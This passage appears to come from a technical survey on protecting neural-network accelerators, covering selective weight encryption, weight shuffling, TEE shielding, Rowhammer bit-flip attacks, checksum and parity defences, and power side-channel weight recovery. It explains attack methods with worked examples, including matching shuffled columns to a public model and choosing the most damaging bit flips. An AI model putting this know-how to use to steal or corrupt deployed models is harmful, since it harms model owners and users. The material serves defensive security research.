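Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on their own scheme, SEAL, in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*. They assumed that a thief probes the memory bus of a device such as a car's computer.

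SEAL encrypts some of the intermediate results as well as weights. A layer computes $Y = XW$, so a thief who saw the input $X$ and the output $Y$ for enough examples could solve for the weights $W$ even if the weights were encrypted.

In a convolutional layer, all the weights that apply to one input channel form a row. SEAL adds up the absolute values in each row and encrypts the rows with the largest sums, along with their input channels. If four rows have sums of 9, 2, 6 and 3, it encrypts the first and third rows and their channels. The ranking comes from research on pruning, which found that a network can regain its accuracy through retraining after its smallest weights are removed.

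A thief who sees the layer's output can subtract the contribution of the unencrypted rows, leaving a sum of products in which both factors are secret. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the thief can't separate the factors. Their argument has a gap, because each channel's value is multiplied by every weight in its row. If one secret input value gives products of 6 and 9 with two secret weights, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Real layers add many encrypted channels together, which makes the separation much harder, but Zuo and colleagues don't show that it is impossible.

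SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the last dense layer, because the thief may know the network's input and output.

To test security, Zuo and colleagues trained three image classifiers on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The thief had another 5,000 images, generated 40,000 more from them and used the victim's device to label them. The thief then copied the unencrypted weights into a new network, set the missing weights to random numbers and trained only those.

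| Share of weights encrypted | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|
| None | About 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% or more | Almost the same as with full encryption |
| All | 75% |

They chose to encrypt 50% of the weights because of a second test, which used adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer). With half the weights encrypted, examples built on the thief's copy fooled the real network about as often as examples built without any stolen weights, or less often.

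This lower rate suggests that the simulated thief could have done better. Zuo and colleagues suspect that keeping the unimportant weights fixed hindered training. A real thief could start from those weights and train them too.

The speed results come from a simulated GeForce GTX 480, an old gaming GPU. Its six encryption engines handle 48 GB/s in total, while GPU memory of that type delivers more than 160 GB/s. Full encryption increased inference time by 39–60%. Compared with full encryption, SEAL ran 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast and cut inference time by 26–28%. An earlier version, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), also stored each encryption counter next to its data, in an extra memory chip, and came within 5–7% of the speed of an unprotected GPU.

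Adding encryption engines would also solve the bandwidth problem, without the risk of leaving some weights unencrypted. Zuo and colleagues consider the overhead too high, but at 1.4 mm² each, the 20 engines needed for 160 GB/s would take up only about 5% of a 600 mm² chip.

Selective encryption also depends on redundancy in the network. *TT-SEAL* (2026) studies networks compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large array of weights with a chain of small ones. Encrypting half of an ordinary network can make it nearly as robust as encrypting all of it would, but in a compressed network even a small unencrypted part can expose critical structure.

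### Shuffling rows and columns

Shuffling leaves the weights readable and hides their order. Suppose a layer has the weights $W$ and the input $x$:

$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 5 \\ 16 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The owner stores the columns in the secret order 3, 1, 2. The chip knows the order and rearranges the input in the same way:

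$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 5 \\ 16 \end{pmatrix}
$$

A thief who uses the stored weights with the original input gets the outputs 6, 10 and 13. Shuffling the rows as well would change the order of the outputs, which the chip would then have to restore.

The new order of a layer's outputs has to differ from the order in which the next layer's columns are stored, with the chip rearranging the data in between. Matching the two orders would save that step, but the stored layers would then fit together, and a thief would have a working network without knowing any secret order between them.

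Moving whole rows and columns adds little overhead, and some schemes shuffle only the important layers. A matrix with 768 columns, a common width in small language models, has about $2^{6260}$ possible column orders, but this protects the weights only if the thief can't recognise the columns one by one.

### Accelerators that compute inside the memory

Some accelerators multiply inside the memory array. The cells hold the weights, the chip sends inputs along the rows, and the sums come out at the columns. Because the weights stay in the array, the chip can't decrypt them on the way to separate arithmetic units, and the array computes with whatever its cells contain. Many of these arrays also keep their contents without power, so an attacker can switch the device off and read the weights.

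Lee and colleagues describe designs in which the secret cancels during the computation. With one-bit weights and inputs, multiplication amounts to an XOR and an inversion. For a weight $w$, an input $x$ and a secret bit $k$,

$$(w \oplus k) \oplus (x \oplus k) = w \oplus x$$

The array stores $w \oplus k$, and the chip XORs the input $x$ with $k$ before sending it to the array. For example, if $w$ and $k$ are both 1, the cell holds 0. An input of 0 becomes 1, and XORing it with the stored 0 gives 1, the same as $w \oplus x$.

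Each weight needs its own secret bit. If a whole row shared one, XORing two cells in that row would cancel it and reveal whether the two weights are equal. The secret is therefore as large as the network, and Lee and colleagues identify generating it as the main overhead. For a 100 MB network, an AES engine that produces 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz would take 6.25 ms per pass through the weights. The chip would also have to move as much secret data to the array as it would otherwise have moved weight data, which loses much of the advantage of computing in memory.

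Using fewer secret bits weakens the protection. Some designs flip entire rows and columns of bits, which takes only 512 secret bits for a 256-by-256 array instead of 65,536, but XORing the four cells at the corners of any rectangle cancels all the flips. Another design takes its secret from the values that the cells happen to hold at power-up.

A different approach splits each weight into two numbers that add up to it. The array holds one number and a secure processor holds the other. Each multiplies its number by the input, and the processor adds the results, which doubles the computation. Owners can also shuffle the weights in the array, or fine-tune the network to the electrical characteristics of one chip so that stolen weights work less well on another.

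### What remains exposed

These schemes protect the owner's weights much better than the user's data. SEAL leaves half of the intermediate channels unencrypted in most layers, and in an image classifier these channels can show the outlines of the user's picture. Zuo and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the input. That makes sense when a car's owner attacks the car, but not when someone other than the user probes a medical device.

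These schemes also aren't designed to stop tampering. An attacker can flip bits in unencrypted weights and know exactly what changes, and shuffling doesn't prevent this. Zuo and colleagues suggest adding an integrity tree, but if the chip has to compute tags for all the data, encrypting only half of it saves less. Checking only the most sensitive weights would add less overhead.

### Thieves who start with a public model

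The thief in Zuo and colleagues' work had to train the missing weights starting from random numbers. Many owners now fine-tune a public pre-trained model on private data, and a thief can download the same public model.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested partial protection against such a thief. They studied devices whose TEE has no GPU, so running the whole network inside it can be up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore keep only part of the network in the TEE and run the rest on an untrusted GPU, where the thief can read it.

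| System | What it protects |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Serdab | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLU layers |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; it multiplies the other weights by a secret number |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU layers; it scrambles the convolution weights |

The thief built a starting network from the exposed weights and the public model, then trained it with queries numbering less than 1% of the victim's training examples. Against these systems, the thief's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded network. Copies of an unprotected network were 4.24 times as accurate, so partial protection removed only about 10–15% of what the thief gained from seeing the weights.

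Fine-tuning helps explain the result because it spreads private information over the whole network but changes most public weights only slightly. The largest private weights are therefore probably among the largest public ones, and the thief already has good estimates of them.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test SEAL, which encrypts far more than Magnitude, the system most like it, and might do better. But they also varied how much each system protected and found that the necessary amount differed widely between networks and datasets. SEAL's threshold of 40% was measured on three networks and one small set of images, so it may not hold for others.

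A thief with training data but no public model can also benefit from stealing only part of a network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a network's lower layers from power measurements. The attacker keeps those layers and trains the rest on up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. For all three networks tested, the attacker needed substantially fewer images when more layers had been recovered.

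Shuffling the columns of a weight matrix gives little protection to a model fine-tuned from a public one. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column as an arrow. Moving a column or multiplying it by a secret number doesn't change its direction, and fine-tuning changes it only a little, so an attacker can use the directions to match the shuffled columns to those of the public model.

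Suppose the first column of the 3-by-3 matrix was $(4, 2, 0)$ in the public model, and fine-tuning changed it to $(4, 1, 0)$. The thief computes the cosine of the angle between the public column and each of the three stored columns, which is 1 for identical directions. The cosines are 0.18, 0.98 and 0.42, so the second stored column must be the one that was originally first. The thief matches the other columns in the same way, without having to try the huge number of possible orders.

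This attack, ArrowMatch, matched columns with over 98% accuracy in tests on BERT, GPT-2 and an image transformer. The thief's copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 1.70 times for copies of an unprotected model.

Scrambling only some of the weights can show an attacker which ones are protected. According to *MirageNet* (2026), unprotected weights form a smooth curve when sorted, and scrambled ones stand out as anomalies.

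### Repairs and new attacks

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each column before shuffling. It stores

$$w_i' = a_i w_i + b_i v$$

where $w_i$ is a column, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are secret numbers and $v$ is a secret vector. The TEE needs only one product with $v$ to correct the results for all columns. In their tests, ArrowMatch then did only about 10% better than against a fully shielded model, and inference was 2.83 times as fast as with full shielding. They also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

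A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presented an attack that breaks ArrowCloak by exploiting its low-rank structure. Every column receives a multiple of the same vector $v$, so a thief who finds the direction of $v$ can ignore it and compare the columns in all the other directions.

The data sent to the GPU can cause a similar failure. A TEE can hide an input $x$ by sending $x + m$, where $m$ is random noise, and subtracting $mW$ from the result. Computing $mW$ for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE is offloading, so some systems prepare a fixed set of noise vectors and mix them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how an attacker learns the space that these vectors span, filters out the noise and recovers the secret shuffles layer by layer, until the attacker has all the weights.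 SeDA's derived pads fail for a related reason, since they also reuse secret material to save work.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a mask to every weight and builds each matrix's mask from two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a full mask has 16.8 million secret numbers, while two thin matrices 8 numbers wide together hold only 65,536. Xiong and colleagues report a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94, where 1 is presumably the score for a fully shielded model, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. Inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times as long inside the TEE.

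LoRO may share ArrowCloak's weakness, because a mask of width 8 affects only 8 of the 4,096 directions in which a column can vary. A thief could subtract the public weights, look for the few directions that dominate the difference and discard them. The good test result rules this out only if the simulated thief tried it.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the common scrambling operations in one algebraic form, derives a general attack on them and adds two new operations to block it. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, model owners should wait for other groups to attack the new operations before relying on them.

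Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, TEESlice, separates public from private weights before training. The owner keeps a public model as a fixed backbone and trains small private additions that run inside the TEE. The GPU handles only the public weights, so the thief learns nothing from them. In their tests, TEESlice matched the security of full shielding without losing accuracy, and had less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes. An owner who has already fine-tuned a network throughout would have to retrain it to protect it this way.

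Other designs do not split the network. ASGARD extends a phone chip's TEE to include the accelerator and reports almost no slowdown (abstract reproduced in Security Boulevard, 2026). *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects language models with TrustZone, Arm's TEE. This isolation keeps other software away from the weights, but a thief who probes the memory bus can still read them unless the chip also encrypts its memory.

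## Detecting corrupted weights and faulty computation

Selective encryption and shuffling make weights harder to steal, but an attacker can still change them. Authentication tags detect such changes in memory, but they add as much overhead for the many bytes that hardly affect the output as for the rest, and they can't detect errors that arise inside the chip during computation. Defences with less overhead use two properties of neural networks. A few bits matter far more than the rest, and a rough answer is often good enough to check an exact one.

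### Why chosen flips do so much damage

Many accelerators store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127 and multiply it by a scale factor. From lowest to highest, the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128. The weight 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. Flipping the top bit instead gives 10000101, or −123. With a scale factor of 0.01, the first flip changes the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, and the second changes it from 0.05 to −1.23.

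A random bit flip hits the top bit of an 8-bit weight only one time in eight, and the weight it hits usually matters little. The layer adds the error to many correct values, and a classifier's answer changes only if another category's score becomes the highest. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

An attacker with a copy of the network can instead calculate which bit flips would increase the error most. Li, Rakin and colleagues ran this attack 100 times on each of two image classifiers, flipping ten bits each time. All 1,000 flips in the smaller network, ResNet-20, hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in the larger ResNet-18. In ResNet-20, 844 of the chosen weights lay between −32 and 32, so those flips turned small weights into very large ones. Average accuracy fell from 90.15% to 18.01% for ResNet-20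 and from 69.79% to 0.18% for ResNet-18.

### What attackers have achieved

The first attacks of this kind needed 10 to 20 bit flips. In 2019, researchers cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 68.9% to 0.1% with 13 flips. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites this result and a follow-up, DeepHammer, which used Rowhammer on real systems and reduced several classifiers to random guessing within minutes.

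A single bit flip can sharply reduce a network's accuracy if its weights are floating-point numbers. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that most models have at least one weight where a flip lowers accuracy by more than 90%. It also cites tests in which 8-bit integers withstood a single fault better than floating-point numbers did. Language models often use 16-bit floating-point weights, so one flip can change a weight just as much, but the harm depends on which weight it hits.

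Besides ruining accuracy, attackers have used Rowhammer to plant backdoors, according to Hommes and colleagues. A backdoor makes a network misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Others have attacked medical-imaging vision transformers that run on GPUs. Rowhammer needs no access to the memory wires, so putting the memory in the same package as the processor doesn't by itself prevent it. In another attack, flipping a single bit in the code of a machine-learning library reduced a model to guessing. A check that covers only the weights would miss that flip.

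Networks with many zero weights have another weakness, because they store only the nonzero weights and their positions. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that flips bits in the positions, so the right weights are applied to the wrong inputs. After 30 flips, an object detector that had correctly found a person and a horse in a photograph reported a chair.

### Error-correcting memory and running everything twice

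Error-correcting memory usually adds 8 bits to every 64, or 12.5%. It corrects one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detects two, which works well against random faults. Three flips in one word can go undetected or make the memory "correct" the wrong bit, and Li, Rakin and colleagues note that Rowhammer attacks can defeat it. It still makes an attack harder because the most damaging bits are scattered through the network. To change ten of them, an attacker may need three flips in each of ten specific words, or 30 in total.

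Running the network twice and comparing the answers doubles the computation. It detects a fault that affects only one of the runs, but not a corrupted weight, because both runs read the same weight and give the same wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues cite a partial duplication design that needed 40% more computation to catch 60% of faults on CIFAR-10.

They also examined a check with much less overhead, which records the range of each layer's outputs before deployment and raises an alarm if a value later falls more than 10% outside it. This should catch the huge numbers produced by bit flips in the exponent. In an 8-bit classifier, however, the largest values in the failed runs were no larger than those in normal runs, so the check detected none of the failures.

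### A 2-bit checksum for each group of weights

RADAR concentrates on the top bits. When the processor loads a group of weights, it adds them up and computes two bits from the sum $M$:

$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so −98/128 gives −1, which counts as 1 after the division by 2. The chip compares the two bits with a copy that the owner computed from the correct weights and that stays in on-chip memory. Here is a group of four weights:

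| Flipped bits | Weights | Sum | $S_A S_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −20, 33, 12 | 30 | 00 |
| Lowest bit of 5 | 4, −20, 33, 12 | 29 | 00 |
| Top bit of 5 | −123, −20, 33, 12 | −98 | 11 |
| Top bits of 5 and 33 | −123, −20, −95, 12 | −226 | 10 |
| Top bits of 5 and −20 | −123, 108, 33, 12 | 30 | 00 |

The checksum misses the flip of the lowest bit, which does little harm, and the last pair of flips, which does a lot. In that pair, one flip lowers the sum by 128 and the other raises it by 128, so the total stays at 30. The checksum also misses four top-bit flips in the same direction, because they change the sum by 512, which leaves both checksum bits unchanged.

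RADAR uses two secrets to make such combinations harder to find. The first, a 16-bit key for each layer, sets which weights have their signs reversed in the sum. If the key reverses the sign of the second weight, the correct sum is 70 and the checksum is 00. The last pair of flips in the table then gives −186 and a checksum of 10, so RADAR detects the change. The second secret is the spacing between the weights in a group. They come from positions far apart in the layer, so the attacker doesn't know which weights belong together.

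In the tests with ten flips, RADAR caught about 9.5 of them on average on ResNet-18, even with large groups. On ResNet-20, it caught nearly all of them with small groups, but only about 7 with 64 weights per group and no spacing. Catching one flip is enough to stop the computation, so the share of attacks that escape altogether should be much smaller than the share of flips missed. In a separate simulation with ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, about one attack in 100,000 escaped with groups of 32. With groups of 16, the rate was one in a million, but this estimate is based on roughly one escape in a million trials.

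Stopping the network may not be acceptable in a car, so RADAR can also set every weight in a corrupted group to zero and continue. Most weights are already close to zero, so this changes them only slightly.

| Network | Weights per group | Accuracy before attack | After ten flips | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
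| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

According to the abstract, ResNet-18's accuracy recovers to above 69%, but the best figure in the results for ten bit flips is 66.33%. Fetching a clean copy of the weights would restore full accuracy but cause a delay.

For ResNet-20 with groups of 8, the checksums took 8.2 KB and slowed inference by 5.27% on a simulated eight-core Arm processor. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, they took 5.6 KB and slowed inference by 1.83%. The headline figure of under 1% applies to ResNet-18 without the spacing that the defence needs against an informed attacker. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum for accidental errors, took 28.7 KB and slowed inference by about 27% on ResNet-20, and took 36.4 KB and slowed it by about 10% on ResNet-18.

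For a language model with 8 billion one-byte weights, checksums for groups of 512 would take 3.9 MB, which is a lot for a phone chip but manageable on a large accelerator. The checksum formula would also have to change for floating-point weights, where the bit that does the most damage when flipped is in the exponent.

### Attackers who know about the checksum

Li, Rakin and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method but not the secrets. This attacker made ten extra flips to cancel the first ten in the checksum. Detection stayed at about its usual level with the spacing but dropped sharply without it. Another attacker flipped the second-highest bits instead of the top ones, and needed about 30 flips rather than ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. A third checksum bit detects these flips.

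The secrets give limited protection. A pair of opposite flips in one group has an even chance of cancelling, because the key gives the two weights the same sign half the time. If the chip repeats the 16-bit key along a large group, weights 16 places apart in the group always get the same sign, so opposite flips there cancel whatever the key is. The attacker then only has to work out the spacing, which is a single number per layer. With an 8-byte authentication tag, any change to the data passes with a probability of about one in $2^{64}$, whichever weights the attacker chooses.

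Lee and colleagues describe schemes that store a different kind of checksum, plain sums of weights, which can also cover the arithmetic. Take the 3-by-3 matrix from the shuffling example, whose columns add up to 5, 4 and 6. For the input (2, 1, 3), the outputs should add up to 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 32, and the correct outputs 11, 5 and 16 do. If a weight changes or a multiplier gives a wrong result, the totals usually differ. The check needs one extra output per matrix, which is very little for a layer with a thousand outputs. Like RADAR without its key, it misses changes that cancel, and two opposite changes in one column cancel for every input.

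### Parity inside each weight

The lowest bit of a weight matters so little that it can be used for error detection instead. *Zero-Overhead Protection for CNN Weights* (Burel, Evans and Anghel, 2021) replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit. "Zero-overhead" refers to storage, since the check needs no extra memory.

Suppose the parity bit makes the number of ones in each weight even. The weight 4 is 00000100, which has a single one, so the owner stores 00000101, which is 5. The weight 6 is 00000110, which already has two ones, so it stays the same. No weight changes by more than 1, and Lee and colleagues describe the effect on the network's performance as negligible. If an attacker flips the top bit of 00000101, the weight has three ones and fails the check.

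Flipping the lowest bit as well gives 10000100, which has two ones and passes the check as −124. An attacker who knows the scheme needs twice as many flips but can do almost the same damage. The parity bit also reduces accuracy more when weights are shorter, because it halves the number of values a weight can take, from 256 to 128 for an 8-bit weight and from 16 to only 8 for a 4-bit weight.

Encrypting the weights together with their parity bits can make it hard for an attacker to choose a second bit flip that hides the first from the parity check, depending on the type of encryption. Counter mode doesn't help, because the attacker can still flip chosen bits. A cipher that scrambles 64-bit blocks turns any flip into eight random-looking weights. Each has an even chance of passing the parity check, so the chance that all eight pass is 1 in 256. Lee and colleagues report that the chip in *An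 Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, by Maji, Lee and colleagues, combines encryption and parity.

Other designs embed enough redundancy in the weights to correct errors as well as detect them. *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* reports that networks protected by one such design kept their accuracy at error rates 15.1 and 122.5 times as high as two earlier schemes could tolerate. These rates are for scattered errors. An attacker who can place several bit flips in one codeword is harder to defend against.

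### DNN-Defender: moving weights before they flip

A Rowhammer attack takes time because the attacker has to activate a row next to the target thousands of times before the memory next refreshes the target's cells. About 4,800 activations are enough in one recent type of phone memory. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) uses this delay to move sensitive weights to another row before any bits flip. Copying a row also recharges its cells, so the attacker has to start again even after finding the new location.

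The memory swaps rows internally, without sending data over the bus:

1. It copies a randomly chosen row to a spare row.
2. It copies the sensitive row to the place of the random row.
3. It copies the random row from the spare row to the sensitive row's old place.
4. It copies a less important neighbouring row to the spare row, which refreshes that row too and provides the random row for the next swap.

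The owner chooses the sensitive rows by running the attacker's search on a copy of the network. The owner lists the bits the search finds, excludes them from the next search, and keeps repeating this until the list has as many bits as the memory can protect.

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues compared several defences on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. SHADOW, the closest rival, shuffles DRAM rows whatever they contain.

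| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Flips attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71% | 10.90% | 20 |
| One-bit weights | 89.01% | 10.99% | 89 |
| One-bit weights and activations | 90.18% | 10.00% | 1,150 |
| SHADOW | 91.71% | 88.80% | 985 |
| DNN-Defender | 91.71% | 91.71% | 1,150 |

The score in the last row is perfect because the defence protected exactly the 1,150 bits that the attacker tried to flip. In a more informative test, the attacker knew the defence and could go on to other bits. On VGG-11, another image classifier, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips when the defence protected 8,000 bits instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the attack was no better than random flips.

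Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues describe 24,000 bits as about 4% of the network. That must be too high, since VGG-11 has at least 9 million 8-bit weights, or 72 million bits, so the share is at most about 0.03%. But the number of rows matters more than the number of bits. The weights fill only about 1,100 rows of 8 KB, so 24,000 scattered bits would probably touch nearly every row, and the memory would be moving almost the whole network.

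The design adds 0.02% to the memory's area and doesn't change the network's accuracy. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues also list no lost capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the spare rows. Every figure comes from simulations, in which the defence could handle about 55,000 flips in memory that withstands 8,000 activations, but only 7,000 in memory that withstands 1,000. Newer memory tends to withstand fewer activations, so the defence has more work to do in less time. It also protects only against Rowhammer, not against attacks that use a laser or a probe on the bus.

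### DeepDyve: a small network that checks a large one

Faults in the arithmetic leave the stored weights intact, so weight checksums can't detect them. DeepDyve runs a much smaller network on the same input as the large one and compares their answers. If the answers match, the system accepts the result. Otherwise, it runs the large network again and accepts the second result, even if it still differs from the small network's.

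The extra computation is the cost of the small network plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree without any fault. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three possible checkers for a nearly perfect large network:

| Checker's size relative to the large network | Checker's accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 21% |
| 5% | 92% | 13% |
| 10% | 94% | 16% |

The smallest checker is a poor choice because it causes many unnecessary reruns. The middle one would catch about 92% of the faults that change an answer, if those faults were spread evenly across all categories.

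Some mistakes are worse than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign can cause an accident, while the opposite mistake mostly causes delay. In DeepDyve, the network's owner therefore scores each kind of mistake by how serious it is, then looks for the checker that removes the most risk for the computation it adds. The checker may treat two similar categories, such as cats and dogs, as one. This avoids many reruns, but the checker then can't detect a fault that changes the network's answer from cat to dog. On four sets of images, including traffic signs, DeepDyve removed up to 90% of the risk with about 10% more computation.

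This result depends on the fault being gone by the second run. A flipped weight stays flipped until someone reloads the network, so the second run gives the same wrong answer and the system accepts it. Li, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't repeat a Rowhammer attack in time, because preparing one takes minutes, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat it. Reloading the weights from a clean copy before each rerun would correct the flipped weights, but handling each disagreement would take much more work.

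Counting disagreements would take less computation. If the two networks normally disagree on 8% of inputs and suddenly disagree on half of them, something is probably wrong with one of them. A language-model server that uses a small model to predict a large model's tokens already has a similar signal, because the large model would reject far more predictions than usual if it were corrupted. These signals would reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

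Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, recommend another low-overhead signal, performance counters, which record what the hardware does as a network runs. These could reveal that a fault made the chip skip part of a computation. They are less likely to reveal a changed weight, because a chip following a fixed schedule performs the same operations whatever the weights are.

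### A cipher as a fault sensor

A clock glitch or a strong electromagnetic pulse usually disturbs much of a chip at once. A neural network may still give the right answer despite the resulting errors, or it may give a wrong one with no sign of a fault. A cipher on the same chip is a far better detector, because one wrong bit inside it changes about half the bits of its output.

The chip by Maji and colleagues uses this difference. A small circuit next to the accelerator shares its clock and power supply and runs a lightweight cipher called Craft. The circuit encrypts a number several times and then decrypts it as many times, which should return the original. If it doesn't, the chip treats the mismatch as a fault and can halt.

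Lee and colleagues report that the method adds 5.9% to the chip's area and that it detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the tests. The true miss rate is therefore probably below one in a million for clock glitches of the kind tested. For electromagnetic glitches, which had fewer trials, the results support only a limit of about 3 in 100,000. The evidence is stronger than for most defences of this kind because the design was built as a physical chip. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, the journal version, describes it as the first custom chip to combine an efficient accelerator with built-in fault detection.

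The sensor misses faults that hit the accelerator but not the cipher. A focused laser can cause such a fault, and Hommes and colleagues list several attacks in which researchers used lasers to change individual weights as a microcontroller loaded them. Spreading more sensors over the chip would leave fewer gaps but take up more area. The cipher also can't detect a weight that was already wrong when it arrived from memory, so the chip checks the weights separately.

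Hommes and colleagues' own attack uses a fault to trigger a backdoor that the attacker has already planted in the network, for example by tampering with it before the owner installs it. The network behaves normally until an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch produces a particular pattern in its intermediate results. Many backdoor tests look for a suspicious pattern in the input, which this attack does not use. The attack worked on an Arm microcontroller that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images.

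These faults have precise effects on the data but can disturb much of the chip. A voltage glitch reaches every circuit on the same supply, so the cipher might well detect it. Nobody seems to have tried this combination. If every alarm halts the accelerator, a car may need a second system that can take over.

### One defence for several kinds of tampering

Checksums for top bits rely on the attacker changing a few weights a lot. An attacker could also change many weights a little, or alter a whole channel or layer. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, June 2026) proposes a system called PARDEF that is meant to cover all three kinds of attack.

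PARDEF shuffles and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, without changing the network's answers. It restricts the weights to codewords of an error-correcting code so that it can repair flipped bits and small shifts. While the network runs, PARDEF adds some randomness and does extra computation when the network's confidence in its answer is low. None of this requires retraining. Duan and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often against PARDEF than against earlier defences on three image datasets, with moderate overhead. They also tested a vision transformer.

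The assumed attacker knows the defence and can read the protected weights, but not the key. Shuffling should contribute little against this attacker, because the shuffled network computes the same function as the original. The attacker can search the shuffled network directly for its most damaging bits, without knowing where they were before. Rescaling may help more, because it changes how much each bit flip matters.

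PARDEF protects the stored file before the system loads it, and Duan and colleagues exclude flips in running memory. A signature is a simpler way to check a stored file. The owner signs the file, and the trusted hardware that PARDEF already needs for its key verifies the signature before loading. This detects all three kinds of tampering, however few or small the changes. PARDEF is more useful where the device has no clean copy to fall back on and must keep working with the damaged one.

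## Masked accelerators that resist power measurement

Memory encryption doesn't help inside the chip, where the arithmetic units' power use and electromagnetic radiation depend on the decrypted numbers they process. Masked accelerators compute on randomised numbers instead. Masking a general-purpose multiplier greatly increases its energy use, so designers have changed the network as well as the chip to reduce the overhead.

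### How power measurements reveal a weight

A chip draws extra current when its transistors switch, and the moving charge produces an electromagnetic field. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) explain in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* that the switching depends on the data, so measurements of the current and the field do too. For example, a register uses more power going from 00000000 to 00001111, which switches four bits, than going from 00000000 to 00000001, which switches one.

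Correlation power analysis recovers a network's weights from the chip's power use, which depends on how many bits switch. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records the power each time. For every possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would switch on each input, then picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings.

Suppose the chip multiplies the inputs 3, 5 and 7 by a secret weight, and stores each product in a register that held zero.

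| Candidate weight | Product for input 3 | Product for input 5 | Product for input 7 | Bits that switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1001 | 1111 | 10101 | 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 | 1111 | 11001 | 100011 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 10010 | 11110 | 101010 | 2, 4, 3 |

If the chip uses the least power for input 3 and the most for input 5, the weight can't be 5. It could be 3 or 6, because doubling a number only moves its bits to the left. An attacker can tell the two apart at the next step, when the chip adds another product to the same register. Adding 1 to 9 switches two bits (1001 becomes 1010), but adding 1 to 18 switches only one (10010 becomes 10011).

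The attacker recovers the weights one at a time, so a 3-by-3 grid of 8-bit weights requires testing 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates instead of all $256^9$ combinations.

Cryptographic systems usually replace their keys from time to time, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect for each key. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, point out that neural networks have no such mechanism, so the same weights may stay in a device for years.

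### What attackers have recovered

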